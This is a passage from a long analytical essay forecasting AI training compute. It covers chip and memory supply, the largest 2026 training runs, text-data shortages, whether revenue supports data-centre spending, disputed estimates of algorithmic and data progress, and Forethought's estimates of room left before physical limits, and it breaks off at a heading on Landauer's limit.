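Chips turned out to be the tighter constraint, for the reason given in 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processors, limited production in 2025. Manufacturers are spending heavily to expand. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* notes that TSMC alone planned to invest up to $56 billion in 2026.

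The supply of AI chips has still grown very fast. By the end of 2025, companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled during that year. The computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia records sales of its new Rubin chips.

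The 2.5x figure measures growth in new chips, not in the whole stock. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. On that assumption, the stock would rise from 20 million H100-equivalents to 125 million by the end of 2027. That would exceed the 100 million that the 2024 analysis required for its run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about three years ahead of that analysis's schedule. Physical supply therefore looks better than it did in 2024, if customers keep paying for it.

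### The largest runs of 2026

Training GPT-6 Astra with the estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 450,000 H100-equivalents running for 60 days at 40% utilisation. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so it had enough chips for the run, which would have used 27% of them, or just under 3% of the 16 million then operating worldwide. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) provides another check. It puts the largest site's capacity at more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month in December 2025, which would allow a single run of more than 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two months.

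The estimate is plausible, but so is one three times higher or lower. Some estimates of training compute rest on very indirect evidence. Epoch AI, for example, inferred the compute of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores. That is a reasonable way to fill a gap in a table, but such an estimate can't be evidence that more compute leads to better scores, because the inference depends on that assumption.

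Informal guesses for slightly older models are lower. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, puts the largest models of late 2025 at 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, or 2 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training if it had followed the pattern of earlier GPT releases. OpenAI made it much smaller, and seems to have approached 10²⁷ FLOP only a year later with Astra, counting post-training. I think the largest run of 2026 probably used about 10²⁷ FLOP, but the evidence is too rough for a more precise estimate.

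For 2027, it's easier to give an upper bound than an estimate. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-size training runs a month by the end of that year. A single run using the whole site for two months would take about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 2.7 orders of magnitude more than GPT-4. A developer could go higher by using 8-bit numbers or several sites.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

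If the world's computing capacity grows 2.5x a year and the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4x, capacity grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and the largest runs by 0.6. The 0.2 difference has to come from longer runs or from using a larger share of the world's chips. Because run length is stuck at a few months, most of it has to come from using a larger share.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Taking all of the rest would multiply their compute by 3.3 to 5, or 0.5 to 0.7 orders of magnitude. That would cover the missing 0.2 orders of magnitude a year for about three years, but they could do it only once. In practice they can't take everything, because Google and Meta own about a third of the total and want it for their own models, advertising and customers. Deals among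 the three don't increase their combined share. For example, Anthropic's agreement to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre gives Anthropic more chips but leaves the three companies' total unchanged.

Companies have more room to expand their training runs, because a single run uses only a small part of a company's chips. If Astra's run used just under 3% of world capacity, and runs grew 4x a year for four more years while capacity grew 2.5x a year, the share would rise to 18%. A developer with a quarter of the world's chips would have to put nearly three quarters of them into one run. That is extreme, but the 18% share is still below the 26% that the 2024 analysis allowed. If runs grew 5x a year instead, the share would reach about 45%, which is hard to believe. So the chips could support 4x annual growth until about 2030, but probably not 5x.

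Serving users takes chips that could otherwise be used for training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size is growing 3.4x a year, while demand for tokens is growing about 10x. Both figures are rough. Estimates of current supply range from 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second, mainly because generating a token takes much more computing capacity when the model has to process a long document or a large body of code. Estimates of demand range from 200 million to 4 billion. The ranges overlap too much to show whether there is a shortage yet, but prices suggest there is. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

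More efficient use of chips has eased the problem a little, though growth in capacity for AI agents is still far short of tenfold. In the year to November, that capacity grew 4.6x while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

A compute shortage won't necessarily leave too little for training, because better training can save compute later. Epoch AI suggests that using ten times as much compute for training can cut the inference compute needed for the same quality by about a factor of ten. A developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for answering users could instead use 10 for each and get the same results, cutting the total from 101 to 20. This is a good argument that developers will keep training and inference roughly in balance over several years. The argument is weaker over a few months, when a company has a fixed number of chips and must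 divide them between training and waiting customers.

### The shortage of text

Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a training run makes the best use of compute with about 20 tokens of data per parameter. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, so a run on D tokens uses about 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D² operations. Because compute grows with the square of the data, 100 times as much compute needs only 10 times as much text.

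Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens, not counting duplicates, while the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion. Using the whole web would allow a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens, more than the 750 trillion the web might contain by 2030. Much of the web also isn't worth training on. The filtering used to build FineWeb, a well-known dataset, removed about 85% of the tokens.

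The supply of public text is not yet close to limiting models trained with the recommended ratio of text to model size. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP at that ratio needs about 58 trillion tokens. But developers who train small models on extra text, so that answers cost less to generate, will use up the supply sooner. In 2025 Epoch AI found that training sets were growing 2.7x a year and could exhaust public text before 2027.

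The simplest remedy is to repeat the text. If developers kept the best fifth of 750 trillion tokens, a model would have to train on it between five and six times to reach 820 trillion. The most generous case in the 2024 analysis allows ten passes. Repetition only helps up to a point, though, because a model learns less from a page it has already seen many times.

Images and video are plentiful, but nobody knows how much text they are equivalent to as training data. The internet has around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second, the central guess in 2024, they add about 400 trillion tokens and roughly double the supply. But plausible values ran from 2 to 290 tokens, so they could add anywhere from 40 trillion to nearly 6,000 trillion. This uncertainty is a large part of why the range for data in the table above spans more than three orders of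 magnitude. It's also unclear whether training on a lot of video makes a model any better at law or programming.

Models can also generate their own training data. Epoch AI calculated that making a model reason step by step takes about ten times as much compute per answer, and improves the answers about as much as ten times the training compute would. A developer could use such answers to train a model ten times larger. Generating them would take about as much compute as the training, so a run on synthetic data would need twice the compute, a loss of 0.3 orders of magnitude. If this works, it would overcome the data shortage with only a modest loss. But errors could build up as models learn from the output of other models, especially where the answers are hard to check.

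Reinforcement learning avoids much of this danger where software can check the results. It also needs little human writing. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions to train its reasoning model R1, which generated trillions of tokens of attempts from them. The main constraint on this kind of training is the supply of good problems with checkable answers. Some early research suggests that it mostly helps a model use abilities it already has, in which case it can't fully replace new data. But it gives developers a useful way to use more compute, so a shortage of text is unlikely to stop training compute from growing before 2030, though the shortage could well make each order of magnitude less valuable.

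### Whether revenue supports the spending

In 2025, Epoch AI expected the chips and equipment for the largest training run of 2030 to cost about $200 billion. Developers' budgets are rising toward that amount. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its spending is growing 4x a year.

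Anthropic's revenue, at least, has caught up with its spending on compute. In December 2025 the company's optimistic projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, as Epoch AI reports from press coverage. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May, more than the $40 billion a year it was spending on compute several months later. Growth at that speed can't last, since tripling every quarter means 81-fold growth in a year. But the revenue so far answers the older objection that nobody would pay enough for AI to cover the cost of computing it. Anthropic still has salaries and other costs, and OpenAI may be in a weaker position.

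The companies that build the data centres are more exposed. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at nearly $700 billion for 2026, and reported that this still wasn't enough to meet demand. Epoch AI expected total AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together pay about $90 billion a year for compute, less than a tenth of that. The comparison is a little unfair, because a data centre is paid for by several years of rent and there are many other tenants. Still, the builders are counting on a lot of growth. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that five large cloud companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on savings or borrow.

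Cloud companies have been increasing this spending by about 70% a year. Chips are also getting 1.49x better per dollar each year, so new capacity is growing 2.5x a year, the current trend. If AI capital spending is $1 trillion in 2027 and keeps growing by 70% a year, it will reach $4.9 trillion in 2030, or nearly 5% of the world's present economic output. Once developers can no longer increase their share of computing capacity, spending would have to grow 2.7x a year for training runs to keep growing 4x a year. From the same starting point, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of present world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

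This could happen. The world pays about $60 trillion a year for labour, so AI that could do a good part of that work would justify trillions in investment. But the later orders of magnitude depend on the earlier ones producing very capable AI. The forecast is better supported up to about 2028, because many of the chips are on order and sites are under construction.

If spending on chips stopped growing, training compute would still grow, but more slowly. Suppose the stock of chips reaches 125 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, and spending then stays at its 2027 level. Companies would keep adding chips, and each year's chips would provide 1.49x as much performance per dollar as the previous year's. If no chips wore out, the stock would grow about fivefold by the end of 2030, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.2 on the current trend. Developers could still raise the share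 of compute they put into their largest training runs, so those runs might grow somewhat faster than the stock for a few more years.

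## How are better algorithms and data converted into compute?

Software progress is how much less training compute developers need each year to reach a fixed capability, thanks to better algorithms or data. It will matter more to forecasts if spending on chips levels off. Outsiders can track chips and electricity through purchase orders and power bills, but software progress leaves no such records, so researchers have to infer it by comparing models that differ in size, date and training data. Their estimates of one year's progress range from about 1.1x to 300x.

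### Two ways to measure it

The simpler way is to fix a score and track the least training compute any model has used to reach it. If the first model to score 50% on a test took 10²⁴ FLOP, and another model did it two years later with 10²³, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2x a year. Researchers repeat this for several scores and take a typical rate.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports yearly reductions in required compute of 2x to 400x by this method, with a median of around 10x, and calls the method quite unreliable. Each line runs through only a handful of models, so one unusual pair can produce an implausible slope. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

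The other way is to fit a statistical model of performance to many AI models at once, with compute, data and date as inputs. The standard example is the work of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from the Chinchilla formula for a model's loss, L, which is its average error in predicting the next token:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. To bring in the date, they supposed that better methods make a model behave as if it were larger and had more data:

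N_eff = N × e^(at) and D_eff = D × e^(bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates of progress. After replacing N and D with these effective quantities, researchers can look up the formula's inputs and fit its constants by computer. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two rates add. If better methods double effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, they double effective compute every 8 months, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

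The researchers collected over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 that had been tested on standard collections of text, and had enough information to use 231. They tried about 90 variants of the formula and compared how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. Their main estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, which is 2.8x a year, or 0.45 orders of magnitude. The published version gives a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months, or 64x to 1.5x a year.

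The paper's most quoted number is a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023, calculated by compounding a halving time of about 7.5 months over nine years. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so software accounted for 4.3 of the 10.3 orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute. But Ho and colleagues note that they never observed a gain of even 10,000x between any two models in their data.

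They also had trouble separating the two causes, because developers adopted better methods and used more compute in the same years. Some variants of the formula let better methods change the exponents α and β, which makes the saving depend on the size of the run. These fitted the data nearly as well as the preferred variant, in which the saving is the same at every size. The data from those 231 models are therefore not enough to determine whether a compute multiplier is a single number.

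### Why the estimates disagree

Anson Ho, that study's first author, reviewed the available estimates for Epoch AI in 2026. They include a 2025 estimate by Scher, which uses the fixed-score method, and several from Ho's own group.

| Estimate | Method | Reduction per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model | 3x (0.5 OOMs) | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model | 3x (0.5 OOMs) | 2x to 40x |
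| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Statistical model | 6x (0.8 OOMs) | 2x to 50x |
| The same, simpler regression | Statistical model | 20x (1.3 OOMs) | 7x to 40x |
| The same, direct observation | Fixed score | 10x (1.0 OOMs) | 2x to 400x |
| Scher | Fixed score | 16x (1.2 OOMs) | 2x to 200x |

Ho's best guess is 10x a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x. He adds that his guess might change from day to day. Both 3x and 10x a year are credible estimates, but over four years the difference between them grows to about two orders of magnitude, which is larger than most of the disagreement about chips and power.

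Part of the problem is a shortage of data. A usable data point needs a release date, a training compute figure and a capability score. Developers often keep the compute figure secret, and few tests can compare models released several years apart, because newer models soon answer nearly every question correctly.

Parker Whitfill raised a more fundamental objection in a 2025 note on selection bias. The statistical method assumes that every laboratory has equally good software on a given date, which is plainly false. Suppose each order of magnitude of effective compute adds one point to a model's score on some index. Laboratory B has ten times the compute of laboratory A and software that is ten times as efficient, so its model scores two points higher. A researcher who assumes equal software will attribute both points to compute and conclude that each order of magnitude adds two points. If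 both laboratories then make their software ten times as efficient over the next year, each gains a point with no extra compute. The researcher will interpret that point as half an order of magnitude and report a 3.2x gain in software efficiency when the true gain was 10x.

The bias can also inflate the estimate. If B's software were 3.2 times less efficient than A's, B would score only half a point more. An order of magnitude of compute would then seem to be worth half a point, and the same tenfold improvement would look like 100x. Ho concedes that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than his paper's estimate, which would turn 3x a year into about 1.1x. He calls this potentially devastating. At today's frontier, underestimating the improvement seems more likely, since the best-funded developers probably also have some of the best methods.

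Benchmark scores also bias the estimates upward. Developers can train models on material that resembles the tests, which raises scores faster than usefulness. Ho would lower the estimates only slightly for this, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

A larger gap is that the estimates in the table mostly reflect pre-training, because there is little public data on post-training compute. Individual post-training techniques have typically been equivalent to a 5x to 30x increase in training compute, and the first reasoning models' gains on science and mathematics tests were equivalent to about 10x.

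Some estimates roughly agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, lists Ho's halving time of 8 months (about 2.8x a year) next to a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a third estimate of around 3x a year. But the third estimate comes from the falling prices of AI models, which are weak evidence about training, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

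A direct comparison gives better support. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho estimates a gain of 2x to 5x a year from how MMLU scores rise with compute among GPT models. A gain of several-fold a year is therefore reasonably well supported, but a forecaster can't tell from this kind of data whether it is 3x or 10x.

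### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can train old and new designs on the same data and know exactly how much compute each run used. Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain.

They began by taking a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and replacing its newer components with older ones, one at a time. Most of the components turned out to save little compute:

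| Newer component | Older component | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17x |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal | 1.44x |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after it | 1.87x |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05x |

The savings were also smaller in combination. Based on their individual results, reverting four components together should have caused a loss of 3.55x, but the researchers measured a loss of 1.33x. When the rest of a system has been designed around a component, that component may look more valuable than it is.

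Next they trained Transformers and LSTMs, the type of network that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. For both types, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute. Ten times as much compute reduces it by about 19% for a modern Transformer but only 14% for an LSTM. As runs get bigger, an LSTM therefore needs an ever larger multiple of the Transformer's compute to reach the same loss.

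In the first version of the paper, the multiple was 6.3x for a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x for one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶. Between these two points, compute grew 30-fold (1.48 orders of magnitude) and the multiple grew 4.1-fold (0.62). Each order of magnitude of compute therefore added about 0.42 orders of magnitude to the multiple. Continuing at that rate gives:

| Size of the Transformer run (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need, as a multiple | Basis |
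|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.3x | Experiment |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ | 26x | Experiment |
| 10¹⁸ | 110x | Extrapolation |
| 10²⁰ | 760x | Extrapolation |
| 10²³ | 14,000x | Extrapolation |

The published figure for 10²³ FLOP was over 20,000x, or 2.23x a year over the period studied. A line through two of the runs gives 14,000x, which is within 0.2 orders of magnitude of the published figure. The two should not match exactly, because the researchers fitted curves to all their runs.

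The 10²³ FLOP figure is a very long extrapolation. It is at least six orders of magnitude above the LSTM runs, which all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and at least five above the Transformer runs, which used no more than 10¹⁸. Frontier runs are thousands of times larger still. The final experiments took three days on eight chips, and Ho thinks somebody should give the team more compute.

In its abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounted for a total gain of 6,930x by 2023. A later revision gives 3,360x for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 2.1x a year. Ho's 22,000x is about 6.5 times as large. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485x to 35,860x, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The LSTMs might also have scaled better with better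 tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs.

The revision changed the estimated size of the gain more than its breakdown. Nearly all of the gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the switch from the Kaplan scaling laws of 2020, which allocate most extra compute to larger models, to the Chinchilla laws, which allocate more of it to data. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the team's summary of the first version, attributes 91% of the gain to these two changes. The revision attributes 88% of the gain's orders of magnitude to them.

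Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the first version's figures to compare two histories. Along the actual path of rising compute, the efficiency gain is 21,400x, or 4.3 orders of magnitude. With every run held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it is 155x, or 2.2 orders of magnitude. Even 155x may overstate what fixed compute would have allowed, because Gundlach and colleagues counted "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as a constant gain of 2x. Forethought cites two later studies that found this gain grows with scale, though they disagree about its size. One estimates 7x for a run of 10²² FLOP, and the other 20x for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP.

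If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which old method the researcher uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trained a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and changed nothing else, its models' efficiency would rise by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It wouldn't rise at all relative to ordinary Transformers, over which they assume mixture-of-experts models have a constant 2x advantage.

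The team's formula puts the advantage of the Chinchilla laws over the Kaplan laws at 3.7x for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but at over 200x for a run the size of Grok 4's. Most of that 200x reflects how badly the Kaplan recipe would do at a size where nobody uses it. A forecaster who measures progress from a 2020 baseline will therefore keep finding large software gains as runs grow, even if researchers discover nothing new.

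### Better data as the main source of gains

Gundlach and colleagues used the same dataset throughout, so their experiments leave out improvements in data, which may be the largest source of progress. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters have credited algorithms with gains that came from better data. His best example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he says has practically the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. The main difference is the training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's data included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions that closely resemble the tasks used to test models.

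Developers' spending suggests that data matters. Millidge notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as he could tell. But he presents his argument as a judgment from experience, and suggests testing it by training old and new model designs on both old and new datasets, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

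Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of better data and better model recipes separately, on a small scale. They took a public recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models from scratch on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the newest was UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much.

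This is the best direct evidence for Millidge's view, and it also shows why gains from different sources should not simply be multiplied. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0x and 3.7x gives 44x, but when Patel and Han changed the data and the recipe together, they measured 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. In orders of magnitude, the separate gains add up to 1.6, while the combined gain is 1.2. Patel and Han describe the two as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but that does not mean the compute gains can be multiplied.

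The rate of 1.57x is well below Ho's 3x, probably in part because the runs were small. Larger runs could shift the split between data and recipes in either direction. Many improvements to model design help mainly by keeping very large runs stable, so small runs understate their benefit. But strict filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. A large model may do better with more text of lower quality than with many repetitions of the best pages. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until training on all the text worked best.

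Other comparisons of datasets give smaller gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by less than a factor of 3, though the researchers claimed 10x for their own new dataset. None of these experiments covers the expensive data that Millidge has in mind, such as worked solutions by paid experts or simulated websites where models practise tasks. Data is therefore plausibly important at the frontier, but its effect is poorly measured.

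Distillation can make data look more valuable than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of BERT, the larger model it learned from, while using about 3% of BERT's training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's compute gives a gain of more than 30x. But BERT had to be trained first, and the two runs together took about 103% of BERT's compute. Synthetic data has the same problem when a large model writes the training text for a smaller one. Some studies that try to exclude such models still find fast progress, so distillation can't fully explain it.

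### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3

Ho tests his best guess, that software becomes 10x as efficient each year, by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released almost six years later. At that rate, software should have become about a million times as efficient between the two releases, yet the models are recognisably the same kind of network.

A million-fold gain, taken literally, implies something absurd. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, so a developer with DeepSeek's methods should be able to match it with 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A single H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would finish that training in ten seconds. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, runs with about that much compute produced networks with only a few million parameters.

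The gain could still be enormous at the other end of the scale, where the question is how much compute GPT-2's methods would need to match DeepSeek-V3. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers is no help here, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. The other estimates give a rough total if they all apply in full and multiply together:

| Change | Estimated gain | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla instead of Kaplan laws, at 10²⁴ FLOP | 18x | 1.3 |
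| Model recipe, GPT-2 to OLMo-2 | 3.7x | 0.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 7x to 20x | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Public datasets, 2019 to 2025 | 12x | 1.1 |
| Product | 6,000x to 16,000x | 3.7 to 4.2 |

This comes to between 4x and 5x a year and leaves about two orders of magnitude of the million unexplained. The total is too high in one respect, because whenever researchers have checked, the combined gains have been smaller than the product of the individual gains. But it also omits synthetic data, distillation and post-training, which could fill much of the gap. Ho also thinks progress may have sped up recently as post-training has grown. If so, 10x could be right for 2025 but too high for earlier years.

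An improvement in data may have no correct equivalent in compute. GPT-2's dataset had about 9 billion tokens, and no amount of compute would teach a model modern mathematics or programming from text that barely contains them. If the old method's performance levels off below the new model's, the compute multiplier is undefined, or loosely speaking infinite. A benchmark that rewards newly added kinds of data can therefore produce almost any multiplier, depending on which score a researcher uses for the comparison.

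### Why the two terms may not add

Aschenbrenner adds the orders of magnitude gained from compute to those gained from software, which is valid for past progress. But forecasters who change their estimate for one usually leave the other unchanged, and that is valid only if the two are independent.

Gains that depend on scale can't be converted into a fixed amount of compute. In the LSTM experiments, each additional order of magnitude of compute added 0.42 orders of magnitude of apparent software progress. Training compute is growing 5x a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, so this effect alone would look like a software gain of nearly 2x a year, even without new ideas. That yearly gain would disappear if training runs stopped growing.

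If compute grows 5x a year for four years and software improves 3x a year, effective compute grows by 2.8 + 1.9, or 4.7 orders of magnitude. Suppose compute instead grows by half as many orders of magnitude, or 1.4. A forecaster who keeps software at 1.9 gets a total of 3.3. But if 88% of the software gain rises and falls with compute growth, as in the revised paper, software contributes only about 1.1 and the total is 2.5. Treating compute and software as independent therefore overstates effective compute by a factor of about 7. The 88% is an extrapolation and covers only pre-training methods up to 2023, so this example only illustrates how large the error could be.

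Compute also affects which methods researchers find. Researchers who can only do small runs may discard an idea that would work well in large ones. Alex Paino, who worked on the pre-training of GPT-4.5, has also described many ideas that look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Forethought argues that larger runs therefore make good algorithms easier to notice, and may make it possible to use methods that don't work at all at present sizes. If so, past rates of software progress are a poor guide to future ones. Progress with fixed compute could be slower than the historical trend, but each new size of run might also bring more discoveries than the last.

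Gains from data could weaken the link, since better data can improve a model without a larger training run. Ho notes that capabilities kept improving in the year before his review although training compute grew little. Better data explains this more easily than scale does. But most of the public datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same collection of web pages, and filtering can improve a fixed collection only to a limited extent. If developers turn to synthetic data and reinforcement learning instead, they will need compute to generate the text and the practice attempts, which many estimates of training compute leave out.

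## How much room is left before physical limits?

Measured rates of software progress can't establish how much progress is left. Forethought, a research nonprofit, approached that question from the other end in its March 2025 estimate of physical limits, which breaks down as follows:

| Source of growth | OOMs | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 12 |
| Chips close to the thermodynamic limit | 6 | 18 |
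| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's output | 9 | 32 |

Forethought rounded two of these figures down. Its workings give 6.5 for chip technology and 5.5 for production on Earth, so the unrounded totals would be 24 and 33.

The entries in the table differ greatly in how well they are supported. Astronomers have measured the Sun's output, and physicists have a firm theory of the minimum energy needed to erase information. The software entry is the largest and the least well supported, because nobody has a theory of how good software can get.

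### Software, measured against the brain

The software estimate starts from the computation a person uses to learn. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, 30 years of learning (10⁹ seconds) take 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4, according to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*

Forethought compared this with a hypothetical future model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP, which it called GPT-6. OpenAI's actual GPT-6 Astra used about a hundredth as much. If each of the hypothetical model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would be roughly as capable as a person but would have needed 100,000 times as much computation to learn. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be worth five orders of magnitude. Forethought added 4 to 10 more for data and algorithms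 better than the brain's, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published that August, itemises the gains beyond the brain:

| Improvement on human learning | Gain | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a network of the brain's size | 10x to 100,000x | 1 to 5 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3x to 10x | 0.5 to 1 |
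| Better material | 3x to 300x | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3x to 100x | 0.5 to 2 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3x to 10x | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better learning algorithms | 3x to 30x | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3x to 10x | 0.5 to 1 |
| Total | | 4 to 14 |

Forethought lowered the top of the range from 14 to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap.

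The estimated gain from more data has the widest range. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and, at one data point a second, takes in 10⁹ data points in 30 years. Under the Chinchilla laws, a network that size should train on 2 × 10¹⁵ data points, two million times as many. Taken literally, the laws imply that a smaller network with more data could match the brain with 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is less than 1% of the compute used to train GPT-2, which is very hard to believe. A second of human experience probably carries much more information than one token, and, as Forethought concedes, a formula fitted to Transformers may not describe brains at all.

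Replacing the hypothetical model with a smaller run changes the estimate less than the uncertainty about gains beyond the brain does:

| Run assumed to match a person | OOMs above 10²⁴ FLOP | With 4 to 10 added | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ FLOP (March 2025 estimate) | 5 | 9 to 15 | 12 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP (August 2025 estimate) | 4 | 8 to 14 | 11 |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (GPT-6 Astra) | 3 | 7 to 13 | 10 |
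| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4) | 1.3 | 5.3 to 11.3 | 8.3 |

With Astra as the reference, the four running totals become 10, 16, 21 and 30. The estimate that Astra learned three orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person is too low where Astra is worse than a human expert and too high where it is better. Choosing Astra over the 10²⁹ model removes two orders of magnitude, whereas the itemised gains beyond the brain span ten orders of magnitude, including four from the brain's supposed shortage of data.

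The assumption that the model's operations are as useful as the brain's is harder to put a range on. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, disputes that the brain gets much more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 did, and suggests that GPT-3 got more. If that is right, a 10²⁹ FLOP model could be well above human level, and its disadvantage in learning would be smaller than five orders of magnitude.

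The August paper allows 2 to 6 orders of magnitude for the gap to human learning, which brings its total to 6 to 16. That total is measured from the first AI that can fully automate AI research, so the total from today's AI is larger. In a version of the model that starts with 2025 AI, Forethought adds three orders of magnitude, for a range of 9 to 19.

Forethought uses these figures to mean the improvement available with training compute held fixed, not how far a training run could shrink. Cutting a 10²⁹ FLOP run by 12 orders of magnitude would leave 10¹⁷ FLOP, the equivalent of 100 seconds of brain activity, which is too little time for anyone to become an expert. With compute held fixed, the claim is instead that a 10²⁹ FLOP run with the best possible software would perform as well as a 10⁴¹ FLOP run with the original software. That is impossible to check, because nobody can do the 10⁴¹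 FLOP run for comparison.

### Landauer's limit

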